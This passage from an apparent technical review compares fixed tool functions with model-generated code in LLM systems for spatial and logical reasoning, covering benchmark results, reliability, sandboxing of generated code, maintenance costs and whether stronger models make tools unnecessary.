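The choice of formal language also limits what a system can express. ASP can state a default, such as the rule that people can walk through a door unless it is locked:

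```
passable(D) :- door(D), not locked(D).
```

If the text later says that a door is locked, the solver drops the conclusion. Ishay and Lee replaced ASP with SMT, another kind of solver, which lacks such defaults. Models given no guide to either language then did better on the logic grids and planning puzzles, but they scored only about 36% on a test of default reasoning, compared with 93% using ASP. Guessing would score 33%.

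### Fixed functions or generated code

A model that writes Python isn't limited to a developer's list of functions. *GeoJSON Agents* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a system on 70 mapping tasks, with GPT-4o planning and carrying out the work in both. One version could call 40 fixed functions, and the other wrote and ran its own code.

| Tasks | Number | Fixed functions | Generated code |
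|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40 | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Intermediate | 20 | 85% | 100% |
| Advanced | 10 | 60% | 90% |
| All | 70 | 86% | 97% |

The gap widens as the tasks get harder, but missing functions may not be the reason, because Luo and colleagues designed the 40 functions to be sufficient for the benchmark. The model still has to choose and combine them. In one advanced task, mapping the population density of Pennsylvania's counties, the version with fixed functions added a column for density, then called the wrong function to fill it in and never recovered. The other version looked at the data first, found the columns for land area and population, and wrote the division itself.

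The advantage of generated code over fixed functions also depends on how well the model programs. With GLM-4, an older model from Zhipu AI, generated code solved 47 tasks and fixed functions solved 46.

These scores don't measure reliability, because Luo and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. A system that succeeds 40% of the time would pass such a test 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). They describe fixed functions as more stable because GPT-4o needed slightly fewer rounds per task with them (1.27) than with code (1.35). But GPT-4o mini needed more rounds with functions (2.43) than with code (1.65).

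Writing code helps more when the model can see partial results as it goes. *SpatialClaw* tested Google's Gemma 4 31B with three ways of using the same tools on 20 image and video benchmarks. The model averaged 53.4% without tools, 55.2% when it wrote one complete program in advance, 56.7% when it made structured calls one at a time, and 59.9% when it wrote code step by step. In a separate test with a smaller Gemma model, removing the ready-made helper functions lowered the score by only half a point, since the model could write its own.

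### What generated code gives up

A developer can test 40 functions before release but not a program the model hasn't written yet, and that program may differ each time someone asks the same question.

Generated code is also a security risk. A distance function can only return a distance, but a program can do anything its environment allows, such as deleting files or sending data to a stranger. SpatialClaw inspects each piece of code before running it and rejects any that opens files, connects to the network or runs code that it has built itself. A second check looks for patterns that the first misses, and a time limit stops code that runs for too long.

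These restrictions remove some of the generality. An agent that can't reach the network can't look up a bus timetable unless the developer provides a tool for it. SpatialClaw also stops any program that combines an object's outline from one video frame with distances from another, and it names the frames. Without this check, the mistake would produce no error message.

### Systems that write their own functions

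ViperGPT and VisProg, two systems from 2023, answer questions about pictures by writing short programs that call functions chosen by their designers. *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* (Marsili et al., 2025) describes VADAR, which writes its own function library. Language models read a set of questions, propose functions that might help and write the code for them. For each question, a model then writes a program that combines these functions with existing tools for detecting objects and estimating depth.

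The table compares them on Omni3D-Bench, a set of 501 questions about photographs. One question is how many cabinets, stacked up, would match the combined height of a sofa and a television. Scores in the bottom row include partial credit for close estimates, so an answer 12% off scores 80 out of 100.

| Type of question | VisProg | ViperGPT | VADAR | GPT-4o without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 54.7 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 65.3 |
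| Multiple choice | 25.9 | 42.4 | 57.6 | 60.5 |
| Counting | 2.9 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 18.6 |
| Measurements | 0.9 | 15.4 | 35.5 | 26.7 |

VADAR did much better than ViperGPT on multiple-choice and measurement questions, but the functions it invented may explain little of that lead. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Transductive Visual Programming*, found that 94.2% of VADAR's programs relied on the basic tools it started with. A function that a model invents before solving any problems may seem useful but not fit any of them.

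Their own system first solves problems with basic tools, then turns steps that recur in successful programs into new functions. It scored 33.3% overall, compared with 29.9% for VADAR and 27.2% for GPT-4o without tools. The system scored 31.7% without new functions, so most of the improvement came from showing the model its earlier solutions. GPT-4o also judged the quality of the programs, although it got only about a quarter of the questions right by itself.

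VADAR did not carry over well to other tests. With Gemma 4 31B, it scored 7 to 25 points lower than the same model without tools on the four single-image benchmarks that SpatialClaw's developers tried. It also can't handle video or several images at once. VADAR's developers report that most errors come from the vision tools, such as missing a partly hidden object, and that it often struggles with questions that need five or more steps.

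VADAR's results also vary more between runs than those of systems with fixed functions. On Omni3D-Bench, Marsili and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.8 points for VADAR, compared with 0.3 for ViperGPT and VisProg.

### Building, maintaining and waiting

A tool needs documentation as well as code. Luo and colleagues described each of their 40 functions in two formats, one for the model to read and one for the software that checks calls. Their system also needed a separate planning step, without which accuracy fell from 86% to 46% with fixed functions and from 97% to 59% with generated code.

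A tool library that grows automatically also needs maintenance. The system built by Wu and colleagues ended up with one function for comparing the sizes of two objects and another for comparing groups. To keep the library short, the system merged the two into a more general function, then retested the new function on every example that had used either.

Changing the model or the software around it can also undo earlier work. Wang, Sun and Kuhn found that each model made different errors. DeepSeek wrote invalid syntax, GPT-4o mini put inputs in the wrong order, and Llama 3 more often produced programs that ran but returned nothing. *S-Agent 2.0* tested the same tools and model inside three coding agents. On ReVSI, a benchmark about videos of rooms, the combination scored 82.3 in the open-source OpenHands, 79.1 in Claude Code and 76.6 in OpenAI's Codex.

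More general methods take longer to answer. VADAR spends about a minute writing its functions, then about 42 seconds writing and running a program for each question. A fixed distance function returns a result almost instantly, though the model still has to write the call. Each round of repair adds another request to the model, and Wang, Sun and Kuhn stopped at three rounds because of the cost. Ishay and Lee spent about $3,800 on model use for their main experiments.

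### Do better models make tools unnecessary?

Some tools become less useful as models improve. On MMSI-Bench, which asks about several pictures of one scene, *S-Agent 2.0* reports scores without tools of 41.9 for GPT-5.4, 53.2 for GPT-5.6 and 71.0 for GPT-6. SpatialClaw running on Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.0, less than GPT-6 scored without tools. A developer who had built SpatialClaw's tools for a 2025 model could now get a higher score by switching to GPT-6 and removing the tools.

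The results on ReVSI show that this depends on the type of question.

| System | Distances | Relative direction | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, no tools | 70.1 | 78.3 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with SpatialClaw | 89.9 | 63.3 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with S-Agent 2.0 | 88.2 | 97.6 | 90.5 |
| GPT-6, no tools | 72.5 | 95.7 | 84.2 |

GPT-6 needs little help with direction, but a weaker model with either set of tools scored far higher than GPT-6 on distances. SpatialClaw's overall gain of 2.7 points includes a 20-point rise on distances and a 15-point fall on direction. The fall probably comes from mismatched conventions between the tools and the model. S-Agent 2.0 reports cases in which SpatialClaw's tools measured correctly, but the model read the result in the wrong frame of reference or reversed its sign.

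S-Agent 2.0 returns each measurement with a sentence interpreting it, such as which object is to the left of which. Removing those sentences lowered scores by only about one point. Removing the model's ability to add things to the scene lowered them by 8.8 points on MMSI-Bench and 5.9 on ReVSI. The model needs this ability when, for example, a question is about what is to the left of someone standing at a window but nobody is in the picture. No detector can find that person, so the model has to place one there before the tools can measure anything.

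Better reasoning won't replace tools that supply facts, as the *LimoBench* results without map tools showed. Whenever the model changes, a developer can rerun the tests with each tool that only calculates switched off, and drop the ones that no longer help.
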